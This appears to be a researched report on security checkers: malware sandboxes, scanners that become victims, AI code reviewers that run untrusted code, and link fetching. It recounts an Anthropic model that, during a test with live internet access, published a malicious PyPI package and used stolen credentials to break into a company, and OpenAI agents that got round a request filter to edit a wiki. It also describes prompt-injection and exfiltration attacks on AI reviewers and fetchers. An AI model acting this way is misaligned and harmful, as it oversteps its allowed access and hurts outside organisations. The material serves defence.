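Longer runs did not help a machine-learning classifier either. The researchers trained it on 6,000 malicious and 1,500 harmless programs that all ran for at least five minutes. They scored it by how often it ranked a random malicious program above a random harmless one. It scored 0.968 with the first minute of data and 0.966 with the first ten minutes.

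A newer measurement supports a slightly longer run. HEP Journals' *Optimizing Sandbox Execution Time to Improve Cyber Threat Intelligence Collection* (2026) announces a study of 111,747 samples by researchers at three Chinese universities. More than 90% of the useful information appeared within three minutes. The chance of seeing anything new was 9.2% after three minutes and 5.6% after ten, and the researchers recommend stopping after three to five minutes.

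The right time limit depends on what the run is for. In an earlier study, Rossow and others ran malware for up to an hour and found that only 23.6% of the servers it contacted had appeared in the first five minutes. Someone who wants to block all of an attacker's servers therefore needs much longer runs than someone who wants a verdict on an attachment. In all these studies, malware that recognised the sandbox and did something harmless until the time was up would have produced a recording that looked complete.

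Attackers can also try to delay malicious behavior until a short run ends. Küchler and colleagues found that simple delays made a notable difference to only about 3% of samples. Four of the 32 sandboxes they probed already cut such delays short, and they recommend that all commercial sandboxes do the same.

### When the scanner becomes the victim

A scanner receives malicious files all day, often has wide access to the systems it protects, and has to interpret dozens of file formats. A flaw in any of its components can let an attacker break in when it scans a file.

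In December 2015, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, reported a flaw in network appliances made by the security company FireEye. The appliances extracted files from a company's incoming traffic for analysis. One component was supposed to take Java programs apart for other software to examine, but an attacker could make it run them instead. The attacker only had to email the program to someone in the company. Nobody had to open the email, because the appliance inspected attachments as they arrived. The attacker would then control a machine with access to much of the company's traffic. FireEye fixed the flaw within two days.

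In May 2017, the same two researchers reported a similar problem in Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine, the scanner inside Windows Defender. The engine scanned new files automatically and ran outside any sandbox, with the highest privileges on the computer. A file that exploited the flaw could take over the computer as soon as the engine scanned it. Microsoft released a fix within days.

As a longer-term answer, Microsoft announced in October 2018 that Defender could run in its own sandbox. Its engineers had split the scanner in two. The part that interprets untrusted files runs with few privileges, while the part that inspects the whole computer and removes malware keeps its wider access. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the first part gains little without also finding a way into the second. Microsoft said it had seen no real attacks of this kind on Defender. Users initially had to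 turn the feature on themselves.

In 2026 a security company suffered a real break-in through its scanner that involved no undiscovered flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incident. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model taking a hacking test that mistakenly had live internet access, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it.

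One of the 15 was the security company's scanner, which routinely installed packages from PyPI to check them for malware. Installing this one ran its hidden code, which sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up. The model then used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure. It had not chosen the company as a target, and had no information that the company existed when it uploaded the package.

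Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. If so, that was an odd assumption for a malware scanner, since anyone can publish on PyPI and the scanner was meant to find the malicious packages there. The scanner had already run the code before it could classify it as safe or malicious.

The damage was possible only because the scanner could execute the package, connect to an outside address it had no reason to contact, and reach credentials that worked elsewhere in the company. Reading the package's contents before installing it might have exposed the hidden code. Rules like GQ's, which block unknown destinations by default, would probably have kept the credentials from being sent out. If the scanner had followed the general rule that a checker holds no credentials that work elsewhere, the stolen ones would have been useless.

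The published account comes from Anthropic, which developed the model that carried out the attack. It does not identify the company, the credentials or the systems that the model entered with them, and it gives almost no detail about the other 14 machines. In July 2026, while reviewing records of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic discovered this attack and two others in which its models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

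The previous section's calculation assumed that a malicious file has a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromising the checker. That figure makes sense if the malware has to break out of a sandbox. But if a scanner runs untrusted code beside its own credentials, any package written to steal them may be almost certain to succeed.

### AI analysts that use these tools

Reading a sandbox report takes skill and time, and analysts have far more files than they can examine. In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, an AI system that investigates a program without clues about its origin or purpose. A language model chooses among tools that include decompilers, which turn a finished program back into something like source code, and sandboxes that analyse a program's memory. The system records the evidence behind each conclusion so that a person can check it.

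Microsoft reported the system's precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious files that the system flags) in two tests. On a public collection of Windows drivers (programs that let Windows control hardware), precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.83. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for a human expert. On those files, precision was 0.89 and recall was only 0.26.

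The second test is closer to the job a company would want such a system to do, because easier files would never reach it. For every 100 malicious files like these, Project Ire would flag 26, and it would wrongly flag about three harmless files. A flag was good evidence that a file was malicious, but the lack of one was very weak evidence that the file was safe. The models behind these results are now more than a year old, so current systems may do considerably better.

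Later systems give the language model narrower jobs. Saul and colleagues' system used it mainly to write detection rules. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) uses a model to write rules that get the sandbox past a program's defences against analysis. The results varied widely between malware families. For Injectorx and Jalapeno, the new system succeeded with a sample where every existing sandbox in the comparison had failed. For SmokeLoader, the best existing sandbox succeeded with 38 samples and the new system with none. The new system therefore looks more useful as an addition to existing sandboxes than as a replacement.

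Malware authors have started to include text aimed at the AI systems that analyze their programs. The program that Check Point Research described in 2025 contained both an instruction to report that it was clean and checks for sandboxes, so its author was trying to defeat both kinds of analysis. Neither that instruction nor the Mac malware's false system messages is known to have worked.

Such text has more opportunities to influence an AI analyst that operates a sandbox than one that only reads files. It can reach the model through the program's code or the sandbox report, which repeats file names and messages that the attacker chose. If it succeeds, it may change more than the verdict, because a model that controls the sandbox's settings could open the network to the malware or end the run before the malware acts. GQ kept the server that decided which traffic could leave separate from the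 machines that ran the malware. A similar precaution is to let the AI analyst request a longer run or a connection to a particular server, but leave the decision to fixed rules or a person who has not read the attacker's text.

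## AI reviewers that run the code they review

Unlike malware analysts, who examine files that may be malicious, code reviewers mostly examine software meant to be useful. They look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes an attacker could exploit. Developers keep a program's code in a shared repository. To change the code, people submit a pull request, which an AI reviewer can comment on before the developers accept it. In open-source software, the pull request may come from a stranger.

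A reviewer that only reads the code has to guess whether a suspected vulnerability is real, and every false alarm wastes a developer's time. If the reviewer runs the program and makes it fail in the predicted way, the vulnerability is real. But this requires the reviewer to run code that it has no reason to trust.

### What a working trigger proves

OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes a flaw that static analysis can miss. A web application receives an address, checks that it leads to a permitted site, decodes it and sends the user there. A static tool can detect the check, but decoding can change where the address leads, so the user may end up on a site the check would have refused. Express, a framework for building web applications, had a similar vulnerability in 2024. Codex Security, OpenAI's AI reviewer, isolates the few lines that handle the address,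 tries many inputs on them and, where possible, carries out the whole attack in a sandbox.

A language model may report that an attack worked when it did not, so something other than the model should confirm the result. The system in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) prepares a harmless signal for each type of vulnerability. For example, to test whether an attacker could make a program open files it shouldn't, the system creates a marked file and counts the attack as successful only if that file's contents appear in the output.

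DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked on 53 software projects for about 143 hours without human help. To get credit for finding a vulnerability, a system had to submit a trigger, an input that made the program misbehave. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 that the organisers had not planted. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later raised that count to 25.

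Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs without using a language model, could trigger 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. The contest systems triggered 22 others. Triggering many of these required understanding a file format or working out which input would get past a check.

The contest also tested how well the systems could judge other tools' warnings. The organisers sent them 13 reports in the format that static analysis tools use, of which eight were correct and five were false. Five teams had these results:

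| Team | Main evidence for its verdict | Reports judged | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | A working trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Fuzzing Brain | A working trigger, or otherwise a model's judgement | 7 | 7 |
| Team Atlanta | A working trigger | 8 | 6 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | A model's judgement, or a working trigger if the model was unsure | 13 | 10 |
| Shellphish | A model's judgement | 13 | 9 |

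The teams that looked for triggers were right in 14 of 16 verdicts, and the teams that relied mainly on a model's judgement were right in 19 of 26. Thirteen reports are too few for a precise comparison. The teams that looked for triggers also left many reports unjudged, because failing to find a trigger does not prove a report false. Team Atlanta's two mistakes came from matching triggers to false reports. A trigger proves that the program has some fault, but the reviewer still has to check that the fault is the one the report describes.

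A valid trigger can fail on some runs. One planted vulnerability crashed its program only on the second attempt. The organisers ran each trigger 100 times by default, but systems that tried a trigger only once discarded valid ones as failures.

Running a program is weaker evidence that a repair has worked than that a flaw exists. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted vulnerabilities, with working triggers, to two AI repair agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. Among the patches that passed every automatic test, human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways that the tests did not cover. Among the five highest-scoring teams in the contest, the systems' patch accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%.

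### Published false-alarm rates and costs

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, which could be triggering a vulnerability, patching one, judging a report or linking related findings. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. That implies about 2,400 successes, far more than the 72 different vulnerabilities DARPA counted, because several teams could succeed with the same one. Dividing the total by 72 gives about $5,000 per vulnerability, including the cost of the patches. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reported a cost of $181 per competition point and an accuracy above 90%.

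The systems continued to find real vulnerabilities after the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 by March 2026, in a follow-up programme that paid them to find and fix vulnerabilities in important software. But other people had trouble using the systems because each depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, adapted the winning system to run elsewhere and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of high severity.

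OpenAI has published less about false alarms. In October 2025 it announced Aardvark, a reviewer that tries to trigger each suspected vulnerability in a sandbox before reporting it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories. That figure doesn't measure how many of its warnings were wrong.

OpenAI renamed the product Codex Security in March 2026. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than 50% during testing, and that in one case the company cut "noise" by 84%. Without the starting rate, a customer cannot tell what share of the remaining warnings are false. OpenAI also improved how the product uses information about each project, so running the code may account for only part of the gain. In 30 days the product scanned more than 1.2 million commits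 (saved code changes) and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or roughly one per hundred commits.

A real vulnerability may still not be worth reporting. Outside security firms check the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models find in open-source software. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if a firm confirms it, even if someone else has already reported the bug or the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix it. A maintainer may find such a report little better than a false alarm.

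### What happened when Claude Code wrote its own tests

In 2025 Anthropic added a security review to Claude Code, its programming assistant. The review reads code and can also write and run tests. In Checkmarx's *Bypassing Claude Code*, researchers Ori Ron and Dor Tumarkin describe how it handled code they had prepared to challenge it. Checkmarx sells its own code scanners, and a few hand-made examples cannot show how often problems occur.

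The review quickly found simple vulnerabilities. It also found one that conventional static analysis tools often miss, in which an application deleted a comment before checking that the person requesting the deletion had written it.

The researchers then gave Claude Code a short function with a meaningless name. To find out what the function did, Claude Code wrote and ran a test, which sent a live query to a database. The query was only for the database's version number. If the function had been written to reorganise customer records, the review might have changed them.

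In another test, Ron and Tumarkin spread malicious code over several files, among ordinary code that seemed to do something useful. Claude Code correctly identified the code as suspicious. To confirm this, it put the pieces together in a test and asked the user for permission to run it. When the user agreed, the test carried out the attack on the user's own computer, though the planted code only opened the calculator.

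Running a test also led Claude Code to a wrong verdict. The researchers had included a real vulnerability in how a program used a data-analysis library. Claude Code flagged it as a possible problem, but tested it with a common attack that did not suit that library. When the attack failed, Claude Code dismissed the vulnerability as a false positive. It had found descriptions of the problem online, but rejected them as wrong or out of date. A reviewer that only read the code might have kept the warning.

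A misleading comment in the code could also lead Claude Code to treat plainly dangerous code as a safe demonstration. OpenAI says Codex Security does not necessarily take comments as true and that a note denying a bug does not mislead it, but gives no test results.

Anthropic had warned users, in a message shown when Claude Code started, that it could make mistakes and be manipulated by malicious text, and had advised them to use it only on trusted code. By default, Claude Code also asked for permission before doing anything potentially dangerous. Checkmarx accepts that it was working as designed when it ran the planted code, although this surprised some developers who used it. But people often want security reviews of code they do not yet trust, which makes the advice to use only trusted code hard to follow. Asking permission helps only if the user understands the test, and people who see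 many requests tend to stop reading them.

Anthropic has since added a sandbox to Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a program inside it can read files but can write only within the project's folder, and has no network access by default. A test in this sandbox could not query a database on another machine or send stolen passwords to an attacker. It could still damage the project, and a badly chosen test would give the wrong answer. Anthropic has also introduced an automatic mode in which software approves the safer actions. This mode lets through about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

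Anthropic's *Claude Code Security* describes a 2026 successor that re-examines each finding and tries to prove or disprove it before a person sees it. *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's security reviewer now works directly on pull requests through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a repository. The reviewer therefore regularly handles code from outsiders, so the job's permissions matter more than they would on one developer's computer.

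### When a static tool runs the code

CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, supplements its language model with dozens of conventional analysis tools. One of them was RuboCop, a static tool that checks Ruby programs for errors and poor style. RuboCop accepts settings from the repository under review, and those settings can specify an extension to load. The extension is a program, so anyone who controlled the settings could make this static tool execute code.

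*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes a test that Nils Amiet of the security company Kudelski Security ran on CodeRabbit in January 2025. He submitted a pull request with an extension for the code-checking tool RuboCop that sent the server's credentials to a machine he controlled. CodeRabbit normally ran such tools in a sandbox, but it was running RuboCop outside the sandbox on a production server. The credentials included keys for several AI services, the password to CodeRabbit's database, and the private key CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub, where most of its customers kept their code.

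With the GitHub key, an attacker could have read and changed code in the repositories that customers had opened to CodeRabbit, about a million according to the company's website. The attacker could have copied private code or substituted malware for software that other people download. Amiet tried the key on only a few accounts to confirm that it worked, and did not explore the server further for fear of disrupting it.

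CodeRabbit's AI review correctly warned of a critical security risk in the pull request while CodeRabbit's own server was running the code. The warning could help a developer decide whether to accept the change, but it could not protect the server, because RuboCop could run the code without waiting for the review's result.

CodeRabbit says in *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it disabled RuboCop within one hour of Amiet's report, replaced the relevant credentials within three and moved the tool into the sandbox within 12. According to Amiet's timeline, CodeRabbit confirmed the fix six days after the report. The company took full responsibility and found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or attacked the company through the vulnerability. It checked its other services, found none outside the sandbox, and introduced automatic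 checks to prevent the same mistake. CodeRabbit's *Our security posture* also describes alerts for unexpected network activity in the company's sandboxes.

Amiet considers it impossible to prevent every analysis tool from running code, since there are dozens of tools and each update may add a new way to run code. He advises assuming that an attacker can run programs through the tools. He recommends isolating the tools, giving them no credentials, and blocking their outbound access or restricting it to an allowlist.

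Amiet found similar problems in Qodo Merge, another AI code reviewer. Its open-source version let people change settings through comments on a pull request, and Amiet used this to obtain a key that allowed him to change the repository. Qodo responded with a list of forbidden settings. Amiet found a way around the list, Qodo extended it, and he got around it again.

*How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) then describes two attacks on the paid version, which had over 15,000 installations. The software that read a repository's settings also evaluated expressions inside them, and in April 2025 Amiet used this to obtain an administrator key for an Amazon cloud account belonging to Qodo. This time Qodo turned off the feature that evaluated expressions. In September he found that settings could still make the server run a program, and he obtained the same administrator key, which Qodo had not replaced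 after the first report.

Qodo replaced the key and disabled the remaining dangerous features. It told Amiet that the key belonged to a development environment without customer data. He doubted this because some of the machines and stored secrets there had "prod", short for production, in their names. Qodo replied that the names were wrong. Even if that environment held no customer data, his program had run on the production server, which had access to customers' repositories. Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* reports that the company fixed a vulnerability that could let outsiders run code and had so far found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

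### Code that runs before anyone consents

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of Check Point Research describe three ways a project's settings could bypass that question or do more than it suggested. Anthropic fixed all three before Check Point Research published the details.

According to a July 2025 report, settings could make Claude Code run commands at the start of a session. Claude Code first asked developers whether they trusted the project, in wording that gave the impression it would ask again before running anything. Instead, the commands ran as soon as the developer chose to trust the project. Anthropic replaced that question with a clearer warning in August.

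Donenfeld and Vanunu's September report concerned tool servers, programs that give an AI assistant extra abilities, such as searching a database. Claude Code starts these servers by running commands written in the project's files. The researchers found that those files could also approve the servers in advance, and their test program opened before the user had answered the on-screen question about whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this within three weeks.

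The third vulnerability exposed the developer's key to Anthropic's services without running any program from the project. A project's settings could make Claude Code send its messages to another server instead of Anthropic's. Claude Code sent messages before the developer had answered the trust question, and each message contained the key. A thief could use it to run up charges and reach files that the developer's whole team shared. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the problem in October, and Anthropic fixed it two months later.

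Anthropic's account covers three reports of code that ran before the user had consented. In one, commands in the settings ran before the trust question appeared, whereas Donenfeld and Vanunu saw theirs run only after they had accepted. Anthropic fixed these cases by waiting for the user's consent before reading or running anything in the project's settings. It now advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project as they would a request from the internet.

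But the developer still has to answer the question before Claude Code can help review the project. In one of Anthropic's examples, the developer had downloaded the repository to review a pull request. Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend looking through the settings folders before opening a project with such a tool. A developer can do this with a simple text viewer, or open the project in a sandbox that holds no valuable keys.

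Scanners that check tool servers for malicious behaviour face a similar difficulty. A tool server sends the AI assistant a written description of each of its tools, and an attacker can hide a prompt injection in those descriptions. A scanner such as mcp-scan, later Snyk Agent Scan, therefore has to read the descriptions. If the server is a program on the user's computer, the scanner has to run it to get them. A malicious server could steal the user's files before the scanner receives the first description, and then send descriptions that look harmless.

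Reading the server's code and the command that starts it would expose some malicious servers without running them. Anthropic points out that developers can inspect a local server this way and keep using the version they checked. They cannot do the same with a remote server, because its operator can change it after approval. For remote servers outside its reviewed directory, Anthropic recommends a trial with fake data in a contained environment. The same precaution makes sense for a scanner that starts local servers. If a server needs a working password to start, a disposable account is safer than the user's own.

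### Separating the code from the keys

The same combination of untrusted input, code execution and valuable credentials caused most of these problems, as well as the break-in at the security company that scanned Python packages.

| Checker | What an outsider supplied | How it ran | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Settings and an extension in a pull request | An analysis tool loaded the extension | A key to about a million repositories |
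| Qodo Merge Pro | Settings in a repository | The software that read the settings ran code | An administrator key and a server with access to customers' code |
| Claude Code before the fixes | Settings in a project | Claude Code ran the commands in them | The developer's files and keys |
| The Python package scanner | A package on a public registry | The scanner installed it | Credentials for the company's systems |

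A reviewer has to take in untrusted code and often has to run it to confirm a vulnerability, but it rarely needs valuable credentials on the same machine. In DARPA's contest, each system ran on an isolated network and could reach only the contest's server, the software needed to build the projects, and the language models. The systems could still trigger most of the planted vulnerabilities.

A service like CodeRabbit needs permission to read its customers' code and post comments. It can give this access to a separate program that never runs the code, much as Microsoft separated the parts of its antivirus scanner. The machine that runs the tests receives a copy of the code and returns the results. An attacker who takes over that machine can falsify the results or steal the copy, but won't find keys to other customers' repositories there.

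The program that posts comments should have narrow permissions too, because the test results may contain a prompt injection. GitHub lets a service create a temporary key for each customer's installation. If CodeRabbit's server had held only a temporary key for the repository under review, Amiet's test would have given him access only to a repository he already owned. An attacker who sent a pull request to someone else's project could still have reached that project. CodeRabbit also had permission to change code, which a reviewer does not need to comment, and this would have made the damage worse.

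## Fetching and rendering links, pages and documents

A checker judging a link may need to send a request to a server that the attacker controls. The request can reveal information or change something before the checker has read any of the page. A code reviewer can avoid this risk by working on a copy of the code without contacting anyone.

### What a request does besides returning a page

When a program fetches a link, the server learns the internet address of the machine that made the request, the time, and usually the name of the browser or program. If an attacker puts a different link in each email, a single visit shows which email someone has opened or scanned. Nobody has to click, because messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a page to preview it. The AI security company PromptArmor warns that these previews can leak data from AI assistants. If an attacker manipulates an assistant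 into writing a link that contains private information, fetching the preview sends that information to the attacker's server.

Some links trigger an action as soon as anyone opens them. A sign-in or password-reset link often works only once, so a mail scanner that opens it first leaves the user with an expired link. Supabase, which supplies sign-in systems to application developers, warns in its documentation that Microsoft's Safe Links and similar scanners can use up confirmation links.

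Mail software has also unsubscribed people from mailing lists by accident. Many lists put an unsubscribe address in a part of the message that readers don't normally see, and mail software sometimes opened it. RFC 8058, an internet standard from 2017, was written to prevent this. It requires a POST request to unsubscribe, the type browsers use to submit a form, instead of the GET request they use to read a page.

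A GET request is not supposed to change anything on a site, but some sites ignore this convention. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that were doing web research behind a filter meant to block most requests other than GET. The agents still made about 13,000 edits in a week to a dormant German wiki, because its old software accepted changes through GET requests. A checker limited to GET requests may therefore confirm or delete something on a badly built site.

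A checker inside a company's network may also reach services that outsiders cannot, such as an administration page without a password. An attacker can exploit this by supplying a link that leads there, directly or through a redirect to another address. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery. The attacker who stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019 made one of the bank's servers request credentials from an internal cloud service. A link scanner with the same access would have the same weakness. It is safer to run the fetching software outside the internal network and have it test the destination again after every redirect.

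The address can also carry private data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the full addresses that visitors request. If a prompt injection causes an assistant to add a document's title to an attacker's address and open that address, the attacker can read the title in the log. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background when the assistant loads an image.

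### Private links on public scanners

A company can avoid contacting the attacker's server by asking an outside service to open the link, but this gives the service the link. One such service, urlscan.io, opens a submitted page, records its contents and cookies, and takes a screenshot. Anyone can search the scans that customers make public.

In February 2022, GitHub warned customers that a third party had accidentally leaked the addresses of some of their GitHub Pages sites. The warning led the security company Positive Security to examine urlscan.io. That November, PortSwigger's *Urlscan.io API unwittingly leaks sensitive URLs, data* reported that the company had found password-reset links, requests to sign documents, meeting invitations and PayPal invoices among the public scans.

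The researchers traced many of these to security tools that submitted every link in a company's incoming email. Some of the tools ignored the privacy setting on the customer's account and made the scans public. The researchers wrote to many of the people whose addresses had leaked, and only one organisation replied. It had emailed an employee a link to their employment contract, and its automated security process had published the link.

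An attacker could have used such a tool, which was meant to protect employees from malicious links, to take over their accounts. The attacker would request a password reset for an employee, and the tool would publish the genuine reset link that arrived in the employee's mailbox.

In response, urlscan.io made the privacy settings more prominent, added rules for deleting sensitive scans and contacted customers who had made large numbers of scans public. Its chief executive, Johannes Gilger, said a service like this would always carry some risk of unintended disclosure. Sophos, another security company, agreed that the site could not reliably protect people who submitted data they should have kept private.

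The problem persisted in early 2025, when Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues collected 6.09 million public web addresses from urlscan.io, VirusTotal and three other sources for *The Silent Spill* (2026). Their software flagged 12,331 potential leaks, including 26 password-reset links and 12 active sessions for signing documents. They checked 232 of the flagged addresses by hand and judged 28 to be false alarms.

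Urlscan.io accounted for 63.5% of the potential leaks, but also for over 90% of the addresses. That is about 14 potential leaks per 10,000 addresses, compared with 109 for VirusTotal. The comparison is unfair to VirusTotal because the researchers searched it for sites that people often use for payments, sign-in and documents. The comparison does show that switching to another public service would not solve the problem.

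A separate project called LEAKYLINKS found about the same overall rate, roughly one address in 500. Theobald (2026) reports in *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor* that Ali Mustafa and colleagues examined more than two million addresses from six scanning services and found over 4,000 that opened sensitive information, such as visa documents and bookings. Mustafa's team also submitted links to decoy pages and recorded automated visits from third parties after the services published the links, but could not prove that the visitors meant any harm.

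Mustafa suggests that scanning services by default hide links that look sensitive, and calculates that more than 99% of scanned addresses would still be public. Until services do this, a company that submits links automatically should confirm that its scans are private. It can test this by sending itself a harmless link with a unique address and searching the public results for it.

### Pages made for the checker

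Cloaking can make even a careful visit useless. In server-side cloaking, the attacker's server selects which page to send. In client-side cloaking, the server sends every visitor the same code, and scripts in the page control what it displays.

In *PhishFarm* (2019), Oest, Safaei and colleagues measured how much attackers gain from cloaking. With PayPal's permission, they put 2,380 imitation PayPal sites online and reported them to ten organisations that help block phishing. Each site used one of six filters modelled on those in real phishing kits. Simple cloaking based on the visitor's location, device or ability to run scripts made browsers over 55% less likely, on average, to block a site. The main experiment ran in 2018, and the organisations improved their detection after seeing the results, so the figure may not describe today's defences.

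Client-side cloaking was already common by then. In *CrawlPhish*, Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021) collected 112,005 known phishing sites in 2018 and 2019 and found such cloaking on 35,067 of them. The share rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019. Some pages waited for a click or a mouse movement, while others checked cookies or the browser's name. Others delayed the phishing content or showed it only on randomly chosen visits.

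The researchers found the hidden pages by forcing each script to run every possible path, even when the conditions for that path weren't met, and comparing screenshots of the results. This took about 30 seconds per site. The method works only because the browser receives the script. With server-side cloaking, the code that decides which page to show stays on the attacker's machine, where the checker can neither read nor run it. The study also covered only sites that someone had already reported, so it could have missed the most successful cloaking.

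Attackers can also build websites that recognise AI agents and show them different content. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a small site that showed people ordinary technical documentation but showed AI agents a request for a secret stored on the user's computer. The test used Cursor, a programming assistant, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three complied. This was a single demonstration with models from 2025, on a machine where the assistant could read the secret, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

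Hostile cloaking of this kind appears to be rare on popular sites. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to a program that identified itself as an AI agent with what they sent to an otherwise identical browser. Because web pages change often, the researchers also fetched each page several times as a browser to measure normal variation. Without that step, the comparison would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance.

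When the program identified itself as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's fetcher uses, 74% of sites sent the same page, 5% sent a different one and 21% refused. Most of the differences had little to do with AI, since 2.9% of sites also sent a different page to a bot with an unknown name. Only four sites sent AI agents text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. Three offered guidance for agents reading the site or its documentation, and the fourth, a major news publisher, sent a bank's sponsored text. The study covered popular sites, so it is weak evidence of how often phishing sites send agents different content.

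When Chen and colleagues gave six AI models a refusal notice instead of the real page, the models' answers nearly always changed in ways that mattered to the user. A checker that receives a refusal should therefore report that it could not see the page. Reporting "nothing suspicious found" would be true but would wrongly imply that it had checked the page.

### The cost of looking like a real visitor

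The obvious remedy is to make the checker resemble the intended victim. The checker then receives more of the content the victim would, but it is also exposed to more of the same risks.

| What the site looks for | What the checker can do | What this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The name of an ordinary browser | Give that name | Very little, though legitimate sites can no longer recognise the checker |
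| A home or mobile connection | Send its requests through one | The address of that connection |
| A browser that runs scripts | Run the page's scripts | Flaws in the browser |
| Clicks and mouse movements | Click buttons and close pop-ups | Anything that a click can confirm or download |
| Cookies or a signed-in account | Carry a user's cookies or sign in | Everything the account can reach |

Changing the name a program gives to websites takes the least effort. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 61% of refusals disappeared when the same program claimed to be Chrome. But pretending to be a person makes it harder for legitimate sites to set rules for automated visitors. Sites also already distrust names that a visitor can't prove. Anthropic's own fetcher, which sites can recognise from its published internet addresses, retrieved 77% of a sample of pages that the researchers' imitation of it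 had been refused. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that agents prove their identity.

Advice to declare an agent's identity is sensible for an assistant reading the news, but following it would help a phishing site recognise a checker. Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their browser details to blend in with human visitors. A company could reasonably do both, using a declared identity for ordinary reading and a disguised one for links it already suspects.

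The disguised visit should run on a throwaway machine with a full browser, an ordinary-looking connection and made-up cookies. Like a detonation sandbox, the machine can look used without holding anything valuable. A checker can also visit once under each identity and look for text that appears in only one version, provided it allows for normal variation.

Neither approach suits a link that works only once. If the supplier's invoice link contains a long random code, opening it may use up the link or mark the invoice as received, so the assistant should ask the user before making any request to it.

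### Two rules for opening links

An assistant that reads untrusted text and holds private data needs some limit on the addresses it opens. The simplest limit is a list of trusted sites. OpenAI gives two reasons not to rely on such a list. Many reputable sites redirect visitors, so a link can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. A further weakness is that any listed site that accepts data can also receive stolen data.

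**OpenAI's rule** applies to exact addresses rather than whole sites. A separate program with no access to users' conversations or accounts explores the public web, much like a search engine, and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can open a recorded address automatically. For any other address, it either looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

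This works because a URL that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If an injection tells the assistant to add the user's email address to a link, the resulting URL is almost certainly new, so the rule blocks it. OpenAI applies the same check to pages that its Atlas browser and Deep Research feature open, and can show the user exactly what information the request would send.

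OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak data through the address. A public page can still contain lies, malware or a prompt injection. Small leaks also remain possible, because an agent's choice between two public pages can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. OpenAI acknowledges such leaks in its technical paper, as a security researcher who reported the original problem in 2023 notes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The researcher suggests preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session to limit how much an attacker could learn. The researcher also warns that the rule protects only products whose developers remember to use it.

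According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude cannot open an address that it has composed itself, only one that has already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. This stops the same basic attack, in which the model adds private data to a link. Anthropic admits that some risk remains and suggests that developers who are worried about leaks limit the number of requests, restrict the permitted sites or turn the tool off. It also warns that a site's owner may keep any data that an address contains.

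At first, Claude could fetch links it found on pages it had already fetched, so an attacker could supply the next links. Willison (2025) was impressed by the idea of limiting Claude to addresses from the user but disappointed that the rule allowed more. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had exploited this gap. Paul's site offered Claude a series of links, and Claude's choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetcher, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing wrong.

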